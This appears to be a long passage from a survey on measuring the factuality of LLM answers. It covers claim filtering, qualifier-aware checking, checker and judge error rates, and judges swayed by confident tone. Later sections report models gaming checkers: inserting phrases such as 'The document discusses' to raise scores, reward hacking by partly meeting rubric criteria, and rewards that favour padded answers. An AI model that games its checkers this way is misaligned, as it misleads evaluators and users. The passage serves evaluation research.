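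The researchers' own filter keeps track of which claims depend on which:

1. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the earlier ones it relies on.
2. GPT-4 answers the question five more times. A claim that rarely appears in the new answers gets a high risk score.
3. The filter removes claims above a chosen risk threshold, then removes any claim that has lost something it relied on.

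They choose the threshold using *n* problems with answers that people have already checked. If *α* is the error rate the user will accept, the method guarantees that

1 − *α* ≤ *P*(filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

The lower limit holds as long as new problems come from the same source as the checked ones, even if GPT-4o draws bad graphs. The upper limit also requires good graphs. The probability is an average over problems, so a particular answer can still be wrong. A filter could meet the guarantee by deleting nearly every claim, so the share of claims it keeps also matters.

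On competition mathematics problems, the filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. When the researchers gave this filter's answers back to a GPT model to complete, the model's error rate fell further than it did with answers from the claim-by-claim filter.

| Accepted error rate *α* | Original error rate | After coherent filtering | After independent filtering |
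|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 14% | 18.8% |

Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that the original filter removes up to 60% of true claims when users require an error rate below 10%. They trained a model to assign the risk scores, which raised the number of claims kept by up to 141% on the mathematics problems without weakening the guarantee. The original filter also works only on a finished answer. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes applying the factuality control while the language model is still writing.

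Rubin-Toles and colleagues say that coherent factuality would accept a consistent answer that has nothing to do with the question. They considered this harmless in their tests because the models always tried to answer. In Answer A, however, an ideal filter would remove "it works for children" and keep the five facts about the trial. The remaining answer would be coherently factual but would give the parent no information about children.

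### Smooth prose can hide the fault

The words that make an answer fluent sometimes make it misleading. One biography in Chiang and Lee's study describes the historian John Hemming's childhood and says that he "went on to" study at Clapham Grammar School "before" a physics degree at Oxford. The facts belong to three different men, but the linking phrases combine them into one life. The biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

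Human checkers judged 94% to 98% of MontageLie's misleading texts to be smooth, depending on the difficulty. The bridge answer needs no linking word, and Answer A needs only "so". A fluency score would therefore miss all four kinds of failure, and a judge biased toward fluent text may even reward them, a problem covered in a later section.

### When separate checks are enough

Defenders of claim-by-claim scores can reply that much useful text is a list of separate facts. Rubin-Toles and colleagues agree that judging the factuality of each claim independently may suit tasks that only require recall, such as writing biographies. When they tried to draw dependency graphs for the biographies from the FActScore study, the graphs were "nonsensical" and contained circular links, because a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their job, nor their job from their birthplace.

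But Chiang and Lee found the problem in biographies too, where the lives of different people had been merged. The facts in a biography don't have to follow from one another, but they do have to be about the same person, and often in the right order. Checking each claim separately does little harm when the subject is unmistakable, the order doesn't matter and the text draws no conclusions. A table of countries and their capitals meets all three conditions. A medical answer that moves from evidence to advice fails at least the last one, because the advice is a conclusion drawn from the evidence.

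## Applicability, or whether a claim fits the question, the case and the date

A claim can have good evidence and a suitable tone and still not hold for the person who asked. This happens in four ways.

- **The claim answers another question.** A visitor asks whether a museum has a lift, and the answer gives the year the museum opened.
- **It concerns another population.** A parent asks about an eight-year-old, and Answer A reports a trial in adults.
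- **It was true at another time.** A traveller asks whether she needs a visa, and the answer gives a rule that the government has since changed.
- **It holds only under a condition that the answer dropped.** Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example of customers who receive a full refund if they cancel within a week. An answer that promises "a full refund" leaves out the deadline.

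The museum's opening year is a filler claim, and factual precision gives it full credit unless a filter removes it first. The filter has to do more than compare topics. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a working AI search system, gives the example of a question about a company's share price over the next three months. A quarterly report may not mention future prices, but it contains the results and plans that a forecast needs, while a page that closely matches the question may add nothing.

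Zhong and colleagues replaced the system's relevance ranker with one trained to find pages that contribute to the answer. The share of answers that passed an automatic check rose by 4.8 percentage points. The new ranker was also a larger model, so its size may account for some of the gain.

### How splitting removes a claim's limits

The sentence "The drug cut attacks by 18% in adults in 2019" limits its result to adults and to 2019. A program that splits the sentence into atomic claims may produce "the drug cut attacks by 18%", which a checker then accepts. Readers of the claim list see a supported result with no population or date.

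Comparing each claim with its original sentence may not catch this, because the shorter claim follows from the original. If the drug cut attacks in adults in 2019, it cut attacks in somebody at some time. But many readers will take the shorter claim to mean that the drug cuts attacks in general. In the refund example, a careful filter can reject "customers will receive a full refund", because that claim doesn't follow from a promise with a deadline.

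Splitting can also hide an error. If the answer had said "in children" by mistake and the program dropped those words, the checker would find the 18% in the source and the answer would score 1/1. Keeping every detail in one long claim prevents this, but then a wrong year lowers the score as much as an invented result does.

### Checking the limits separately

Liu and colleagues designed TriQua to keep these details and check each one. It works in four steps:

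1. A language model extracts each fact as a base triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Where necessary, it attaches qualifiers, such as a time, place, condition or source.
2. A program joins the triple and its qualifiers into one search query and retrieves evidence.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence entails the fact, contradicts it or does neither. If the fact fails, the model lists every part that failed.
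4. A program counts each base triple as one unit and each qualifier as another. Repeated units count once.

The score is then

TriQuaScore = supported units / total units

The mistaken sentence "The drug cut attacks by 18% in children in 2019" has the base triple (the drug, cut attacks by, 18%) and two qualifiers, the population (children) and the time (2019). The table compares three ways of splitting the sentence.

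| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Drop both qualifiers | 0 errors found, 1/1 |
| Keep everything in one claim | 1 error found, 0/1 |
| Check the triple and qualifiers separately | 1 error found, 2/3 |

TriQua identifies the population as the error, which would help an editor. But 2/3 is a generous score for a sentence that could mislead a parent, and the sentence would have scored the same if only the year had been wrong. The score also counts the 18% fall as supported, although the source reports it only for adults.

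Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with VeriScore, which keeps details inside one claim, and RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers. They used each metric to score 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study and measured how far its scores were from the human annotators' scores. With their main model, the average gap was 8.2 percentage points for TriQua, 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua also had the smallest gap with each of the other four models they tried.

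These differences are small, and the test is a weak guide to applicability. The human scores measure the share of atomic claims that are supported, so a metric can match them closely even if the atomic claims have lost the conditions that limited them. For four of the five models, RefChecker's scores correlated with the human scores about as well as TriQua's did.

The differences were larger on GPT-4's long answers to LongFact prompts, where 39% of the facts TriQua extracted had at least one qualifier. A judge model classified 98.5% of TriQua's facts as entailed by the original text, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's and 92.9% of RefChecker's. The three methods ranked in the same order with a second judge from a different model family.

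On short claims that came with their evidence, TriQua did worse with all five models than the simpler method of giving the whole claim to a language model. TriQua rejects a claim if any part of it fails, so it rejected more sound claims. With one mid-sized model, it accepted 73% of the claims labelled as supported, compared with 81% for the simpler method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that checking every part can be too strict.

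The researchers also examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected although the dataset's label and the simpler method both accepted them. In 20 cases, TriQua had made a checking error or been too strict, for example by rejecting a reasonable paraphrase. In 23 others, they attributed the rejection to the claim itself, which overstated the evidence, had the wrong scope, included an unsupported detail or was badly worded. Some of TriQua's apparent errors were therefore responses to real problems of applicability.

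However, TriQua can't check a limit that is missing from the answer. Answer A omits that the patients were adults, so TriQua has no population qualifier to mark wrong. If TriQua splits A into the same six pieces as before, A still scores 5/6.

### Research summaries that lose their limits

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models broaden the results they summarize. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

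- **From a measured group to a whole category.** A result about the people in a study becomes a general statement such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **From past to present.** One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- **From description to advice.** A finding that patients benefited from a therapy becomes a recommendation to use it.

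Across all models, summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion of this kind as the abstracts themselves. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts did, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
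| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Over the whole study, asking the models for accuracy raised the odds of a broad conclusion by 90%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but they did not test this explanation. A setting that makes the models' output less random cut the odds by 76%.

The Claude models stayed closest to the originals. Their differences from the abstracts were not statistically significant, but they may still have tended to broaden conclusions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote broad conclusions for 40 of the medical abstracts, twice as many as the abstracts contained, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

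The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries from the three models compared (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as in the experts' summaries. Writers in a university press office, who have more reason to promote a result, might have done worse than these experts.

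A summary can omit the conditions under which a result was found. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease, leaving out the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo. A lenient checker could accept "effective" because the drug did beat placebo.

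Peters and Chin-Yee measured wording and did not judge whether the broader conclusions were warranted, so LLaMA's 89 broad summaries were not necessarily false. A general statement in the present tense can be well supported, and the researchers accept that the public often wants to know what a result means for them now. The scope of such a statement can also be unclear. "Children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements differently. The newest models in the 2025 study date from early that year, so its rates may not hold for current systems.

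A summary can also match its source and still be too broad. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A system that reads only abstracts may therefore repeat claims that the full papers make more cautiously.

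*Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating AI extend a finding about a particular model to AI as a whole. Its invented example is a study that tests GPT-4o mini without web search and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".

Every summary leaves something out. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) proposes that AI tools for reading research report how much information they removed and how easily a reader could recover it.

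### Evidence that is out of date

Checking a claim against its cited page doesn't show whether the page is out of date. If the answer given to the traveller repeats an old visa rule and the checker reads the same old page, the claim passes. The publication date is an unreliable guide, because a new article can repeat an expired policy and an old page can describe one still in force.

The search system that Zhong and colleagues describe therefore estimates two other dates. The *content time* is when the state of affairs on the page held. The *expiry time* is a cut-off for the question, before which information no longer applies. A page passes if

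content time − expiry time > 0

If the visa rule changed on 1 June 2026, an article from September that repeats the 2024 rule fails because its content time is in 2024, while an older page from July that describes the new rule passes.

A language model estimates the content time from dates and other clues on the page, and searches for more evidence if these are missing or conflict. A model estimates the expiry time from the leading search results, their publication dates and the authority of their sources. People review the cut-offs that remain uncertain.

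Zhong and colleagues tested each of the two estimates as a separate upgrade. The last column gives the share of questions on which human raters preferred the new system's answer, minus the share on which they preferred the old system's.

| Upgrade | Useful, reliable pages | Answers that passed an automatic check | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From publication date to content time | +2.1 points | +4.1 points | +3.5% |
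| From fixed freshness rules to expiry time | +3.4 points | +3.0 points | +2.4% |

Both upgrades brought modest gains, as measured by the system's own developers. The figures are changes from the previous version, so they don't show how often outdated pages still get through.

The system can estimate the day a page's information refers to, but not yet the full period during which a rule applied. A single cut-off also excludes only information that is too old. If the traveller asked which visa rule applied in 2015, a page about the current rule could pass the date test, and another part of the system would have to reject it.

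### Whether applicability belongs in a factuality score

One objection is that applicability is a matter of helpfulness, which a factuality score shouldn't measure. This is persuasive for filler, because the museum's opening year is true regardless of who asks. If it lowered the score, readers couldn't tell whether a low score meant false claims or padding. What a user needs is also often more debatable than the date of a trial.

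Evaluators can score whether an answer is factually correct separately from whether it meets the user's requirements. Zhong and colleagues have a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on five qualities, including these two. An answer fails if any rating is 0, so true but irrelevant facts can't make up for failing to meet the user's requirements. Weighting claims by importance, as some recall metrics do, also reduces the credit for filler.

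The objection is much weaker when an answer drops a condition, because the omission changes the claim. "Customers will receive a full refund" is false for someone who cancels after ten days. A score that doesn't account for the missing deadline does not measure factuality, even on a narrow definition.

Whether omitting a date or population can make a claim false depends on the rest of the sentence. In their tests of splitting, Liu and colleagues allowed "Alice played for Team B in 2008" to become "Alice played for Team B". The shorter sentence is still true because the verb is in the past tense, whereas "Alice plays for Team B" could be false. Similarly, "the drug cut attacks by 18% in the trial" stays true without the participants' ages, but "the drug cuts attacks by 18%" can be read as a claim about children, whom the trial did not include.

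An evaluator could therefore write out each claim as the person asking would understand it, and check that version. If an answer told the parent only that "the drug works", the full version would be "the drug works for an eight-year-old", which the source doesn't support. The claim about the museum's opening year would stay the same, so it would still pass the check despite being useless.

People sometimes disagree about what to fill in, and a strict evaluator could find a missing limit in almost any sentence. "Aspirin relieves headaches" omits the dose and the patient's age, but few people would call it false. How much detail a claim needs depends on who is asking. The parent of an eight-year-old needs to know the participants' ages in an asthma drug trial, while someone curious about how researchers test such drugs may not.

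## How checkers and raters are swayed by wording

Every score built from claims depends on the checker's verdicts. A checker can accept a claim that the evidence doesn't support, or reject one that the evidence does support. Both mistakes change the score, and together they shrink the differences between systems' scores.

### What a checker's mistakes do to a score

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 20% of true ones. If 70 of a system's 100 claims are true, the checker accepts 56 of them and 3 of the 30 false ones, so the system's measured precision is 0.59 instead of 0.70. For a second system with 90 true claims out of 100, the checker accepts 72 true claims and 1 false one, so measured precision is 0.73 instead of 0.90. The measured gap between the two systems is 14 points, but the true gap is 20.

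*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula:

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Here *θ* is the true precision and *p* the measured one. The sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and the specificity, *q*₀, is the share of false claims that it rejects. The checker multiplies any difference in true precision by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0.7 in this example. On average, it would give 0.80 to a text with no false claims and 0.10 to a text with only false claims. Its two kinds of error cancel when a third of the claims are true, so it overrates systems below that level and underrates those above it. This level varies by checker, and is 0.75 in an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

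Random checker errors affect the scores of short answers more. With this checker, Answer A from the asthma example would score 0.68 on average instead of 0.83. Answer B makes only one claim, so it would score 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. If the mistakes are independent, the checker would score A above B in about one run in five. Checker errors are a bigger problem under the stricter rule that rejects a text for one bad claim, because a text with six true claims would pass only 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

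An evaluator who knows both error rates can undo the distortion by solving the formula for *θ*:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For the first system this gives 0.49 / 0.7, or 0.70 again. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. People have to label a sample of claims to estimate the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an LLM judge that compared criticisms of scientific papers. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and the correction did not change the study's main conclusions.

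The correction works less well with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Applying the judge's error rates measured on one system to another also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on both, which is often untrue.

### Error rates of real checkers

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers on claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Two were GPT models that received the question in a prompt. The other three were MiniCheck models, which are trained specifically to check claims against documents. The first two columns of figures give each checker's average error rates across 14 sets of claims. The last two apply the formula above to those averages to calculate the scores each checker would give systems with true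 precisions of 0.70 and 0.90.

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Score for 0.70 | Score for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34.1% | 12.1% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 30.6% | 16.0% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.7% | 21.0% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 30.6% | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 24.4% | 29.0% | 0.57 | 0.66 |

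GPT-4 Turbo's 0.72 is close to the truth only because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at that level. With any of these checkers, the 20-point gap between the two systems shrinks to between 9 and 11 points. Comparing scores from different checkers can even reverse the ranking, since the better system would get 0.66 from MiniCheck-RoBERTa and the weaker one 0.72 from GPT-4 Turbo.

Error rates also vary widely around these averages from one set of claims to another. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 14.5% of the unsupported claims in one set of ChatGPT answers and 71.2% in one set of news summaries. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a checker's published error rates will hold for a new kind of text.

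Leaderboards for checkers usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy and make opposite mistakes. On a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had balanced accuracies of 68.5% and 68.8%. One of the systems that wrote the summaries had an error rate of 19.2% according to people, 6.3% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 31.4% according to MiniCheck-RoBERTa. The share of its summaries with at least one unsupported claim was 49.0%, 19.2% and 78.8%, respectively.

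Godbole and Jia also tested how well the checkers compared pairs of systems. A checker was wrong about a pair if it reported a significant difference that the human labels didn't show, or missed one that they did. On average, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 20%. No checker reversed a significant difference, although most of the systems were too similar to differ significantly in the human labels.

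Checkers' error rates also varied with the system being checked. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the lowest error rate among small models by 7.3 percentage points and the lowest among large models by 0.8. This made the large models' lead look bigger than it was.

This variation can make the standard correction fail. The researchers measured Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's error rates on one system and used them to correct its estimates for five others. This made the estimates worse in three of the four sets of texts, and in one of them the average error rose from 3.9 to 15.3 percentage points. Changing the score at which the checker accepts a claim worked better, reducing the average error in all four sets.

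### Copied words and added phrases

Checkers treat systems differently partly because they are more likely to accept text that repeats the source's words. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their word pairs that also appeared in the document. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They were also more likely to reject a supported claim if it used different words. For example, if the source text is "attacks fell by 18% in adults", the false claim "attacks fell by 18% in children" copies nearly all of it, while the accurate "grown-ups had almost a fifth fewer flare-ups" copies very little.

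This could reverse a ranking, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose one system has a true precision of 0.80 and writes in its own words, and the checker rejects 30% of its true claims and accepts 10% of its false ones. Its measured precision is 0.58. Another system has a true precision of 0.70 but copies heavily, so the checker rejects only 5% of its true claims and accepts half of its false ones. Its measured precision is 0.82.

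Some checkers can't process a long document all at once, so they check claims against one piece at a time. A claim that combines information from the first and last pages may then be rejected because no single piece supports all of it. When Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was made to work this way on claims from Wikipedia, the share of supported claims it rejected rose from 15.7% to 35.7%.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for other shortcuts in six metrics that compare a summary with its source. They trained a small neural network to predict whether people had labelled a summary as factual, using only shallow features such as shared word pairs, shared names, embedding similarity and relative length. They called a summary easy if the network was right and confident, and hard if it was wrong but not very unsure. All six metrics did best on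 the easy summaries and poorly on the hard ones. We would expect this if the metrics relied partly on the same shallow features, though some of the drop may come from mistakes in the human labels, since a wrong label can make both the metric and the network look wrong.

The researchers then tried to raise scores without adding any facts. They looked for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries and came up with the fragment "The document discusses". They also wrote a sentence that only asserts the summary is faithful: "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

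The table shows the results for two claims that the sources did not appear to support. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to rate, from 0 to 1, how well a source supports a text. AlignScore received the full sentence and MiniCheck the fragment.

| Checker and claim | Claim alone | Claim with phrase | Phrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore: the PlayStation 4's UK release date | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
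| MiniCheck: water has "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the phrase changes AlignScore's verdict from unsupported to supported and nearly changes MiniCheck's. The researchers picked these examples because they were striking, but the average effect was also large. Adding a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15 on AlignScore, MiniCheck and two other metrics. Scores rose about as much when people corrected the summary's errors, and often less when a larger model wrote the summary.

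An irrelevant sentence copied from the source also raised scores on most of the metrics. But MiniCheck often gave a sentence a lower score when it was reworded to include "not" without changing its meaning, such as when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize".

Ramprasad and Wallace defend the test on the grounds that people present these metrics as suitable for any summary and any source. This is their reply to the objection that nobody ends a summary with "The document discusses", so the test shows only that strange text produces strange scores. The objection is also weaker if someone is trying to raise the score, since they found the fragment just by counting common word pairs.

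The most robust metric was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model that the researchers prompted to rate the summary's consistency with its source. The added phrases barely changed its scores, and it reliably scored corrected summaries higher than the originals. The researchers did not test why, but a likely reason is that AlignScore and MiniCheck learned from examples of sources paired with claims, so they could pick up patterns that went with a "supported" label, whereas a prompted model follows a written instruction.

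GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. It sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the source it was given. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain a false statement. It should have preferred the summary that matched the altered article, but in about 3% of cases it gave a higher score to a summary that was true in reality but contradicted the article. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases. Such mistakes matter most when the source is fiction or is more recent than the model's training data.

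### Answers with a known number of errors

A different test is to add errors to a correct answer a few at a time and see whether the score falls each time. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?* with 100 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, a program produced five answers. The first faithfully paraphrased the correct answer, and each of the others contained more errors than the one before. The researchers then scored every answer against the correct one.

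The table gives some of the results. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score fell in a straight line as errors increased. The rank correlation measures only whether the score put the answers in the right order.

| Method | Model | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas factual correctness | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims checked by a small entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
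| LLM judge, whole answer | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge, whole answer | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge, whole answer | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

The six LLM judges had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, all weaker than those of the methods that split answers into claims. In the most useful comparison, between the two Llama rows, Llama did better when it split the text into claims for a small entailment model to check than when it judged the whole answer itself. This is good evidence for claim-based scoring, but in the section on coherence, a judge that read the whole text did far better than FActScore on reordered stories.

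The test favours methods that count facts, because the program spread its changes fairly evenly over the four corrupted versions. One question asks which country the United States won its independence from. The first three corrupted answers give wrong dates, and the third also calls Independence Day "an unofficial event", but in all three the colonies still leave British rule. Only the fourth changes this to Spanish rule. A judge that scored mainly on whether the question was answered correctly could reasonably give the first three similar marks, which would weaken its correlation.

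The judges were also older and mostly small models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The experiments are the same as in a 2025 version of the paper. Gharsallah and colleagues did not test whether padding or added phrases would distort any method's results, and they point out that a metric can track errors well and still be easy to inflate.

### Judges and a confident tone

Researchers test whether tone affects an LLM judge by changing how an answer sounds and checking whether the verdict changes. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs a plain, true answer about what happens to hair after death with a false one that begins "It is an indisputable fact". A judge that prefers the false answer has given more weight to tone than to truth.

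*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that making one of two answers more assertive shifted the probability of a judge's verdict by 0.04 to 0.11 with an ordinary prompt. One alternative prompt cut the shift to 0.02 or less, while another raised it to between 0.08 and 0.14. The wording of the judge's prompt can therefore matter as much as the tone of the answer.

The effect can be larger outside factual questions. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) asked seven models to score job interview answers in a hedged version and a confident one. All seven scored the confident version higher, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. Llama 3.3 70B had the widest gap, averaging 3.74 for confident answers and 2.44 for hedged ones. An employer may want a candidate to sound sure, so this doesn't show that the models would also favor confident wording when grading medical facts. Some of the paired answers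 also differed slightly in content.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges sometimes preferred a neutral answer to one with added expressions of certainty. Such expressions affected every judge in the study, but they affected the more capable ones less.

Letting a judge look for its own evidence may not solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that could inspect a database to see whether an AI agent had moved 200 rows correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 had moved. The judge that had also received a false note from a supposed expert still failed the agent, scoring it 0.70, while the other scored it 0.99.

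### People and the look of an answer

Human raters can make similar mistakes. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to treat the number of sources as a sign of credibility, whether or not the sources were genuine or relevant, and were more satisfied with longer, denser answers. When they asked about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386. The researchers judged that Gemini's extra length did not improve quality proportionately, but the raters did not always criticize its references.

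Although the raters answered a separate question about each quality, they often confused correctness with depth, or relevance with consistency, and their scores seemed to follow a general impression of the answer. In the third round, the researchers asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the raters reported the problem.

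The study had three raters and no control group, so it can describe these habits but not measure them. Its finding about sources is consistent with the much larger set of votes in *Search Arena*, where users preferred answers with more citations.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on wording. The 210 participants read exchanges in which an AI system followed instructions to place puzzle pieces, and they judged whether its latest move was right. Different groups saw different kinds of message from the AI. The AI had placed only 36% of the pieces in these puzzles correctly.

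| AI's message | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| Describes the move | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 36.4% |
| Hedged by the AI's own uncertainty | 61.5 | 50.2% |

People who saw a generic message accepted more than twice as many wrong moves as those who saw a hedged one. A description of the move also helped, probably because it gave readers something to check. The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the main hedges, which no real system could do. When they placed hedges using the AI's own uncertainty instead, people still accepted half of the wrong moves, and their ability to tell right from wrong did not improve as it had with the main hedges. The task was placing puzzle pieces, which is very different from answering medical questions.

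*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found only a weak link between hedging and error in AI answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But 75.3% of all wrong answers contained no hedge, so a rater who trusted every unhedged answer would accept about three quarters of the errors. Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

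### What a better checker would fix

Newer models tend to be less biased than older checkers such as the January 2024 GPT-4 Turbo used in *Verify with Caution*, but even strong models can still be biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of how far harmless padding affected verdicts fell from 0.547 for a very small model to about 0.13 for much stronger ones. But one of those stronger models still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. Taking a majority vote among several judges did not reliably help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model when Anthropic released it in early 2025, remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases tested.

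Evaluators can still use an imperfect checker if they have people label a sample from every system they compare, as Godbole and Jia recommend. The next section describes a human audit of this kind for VeriScore. Evaluators can also report both error rates and test the checker with paraphrases and added phrases before relying on it.

A perfect checker would not make the errors used in this section's opening arithmetic. It would accept accurate paraphrases, ignore the phrase "The document discusses" and reject false claims however confident they sounded. But it would still have to judge the claims as the splitting program wrote them, even if the program had dropped a qualifier such as "perhaps" or "in adults", and rely on its evidence source, even if that source was out of date.

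It also would not change what the score counts. Answer A's F1 would still be about three times Answer B's, and the biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley would still have a perfect FActScore. A parent who took three links as a sign of careful research might still choose Answer A.

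## What happens when models are trained on the score

When developers use the score as a training reward, the checker's mistakes affect the model's answers as well as the measurement, because the model learns to write whatever the checker accepts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as raising the trained reward while the true objective falls.

### Why a useful score can be a poor reward

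In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Ordinary answers are all attempts to answer the question, so those with more supported claims are often better, but this can stop being true once a model is trained on the score. If one of four answers about the asthma drug scores highest because it lists facts about inhalers, the model becomes more likely to write such lists. After thousands of rounds, it may write kinds of answers that were rare when researchers first tested the score.

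*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on medical and science questions using checkers that marked answers against a list of criteria. The researchers compared the checkers' marks with those of three stronger judges. The weaker of the two checkers agreed with the judges' majority on 76% to 82% of test items. Its marks rose sharply during training, while the judges' marks rose much less and then levelled off. One way the models gained undeserved marks was to meet only part of a criterion that had several parts.

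A checker with 92% agreement reduced this problem but did not remove it. Judges who saw no criteria preferred the original model even to one trained with strong checkers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct and less relevant.

### The FactGRPO reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, proposes a reward meant to prevent such tricks. Later researchers call the method FactGRPO. If an answer makes *T* claims and evidence supports *S* of them, then

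reward = *S* / (1 + *T*) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μJ*

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. *J*, the relevance term, is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. The main version sets *λ* to 0 and *μ* to 0.1, so it has no separate detail term and relevance adds at most 0.1. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

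The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. At a precision of *P*, the first term equals *PT* / (1 + *T*), which rises with *T*.

| Claims | Supported | Precision | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The term never exceeds *P*, so short answers gain most from extra claims. Adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term whenever its chance of being supported is greater than *S* / (1 + *T*). An obvious truth about asthma almost always meets this condition, while a doubtful claim that addresses the parent's question often does not.

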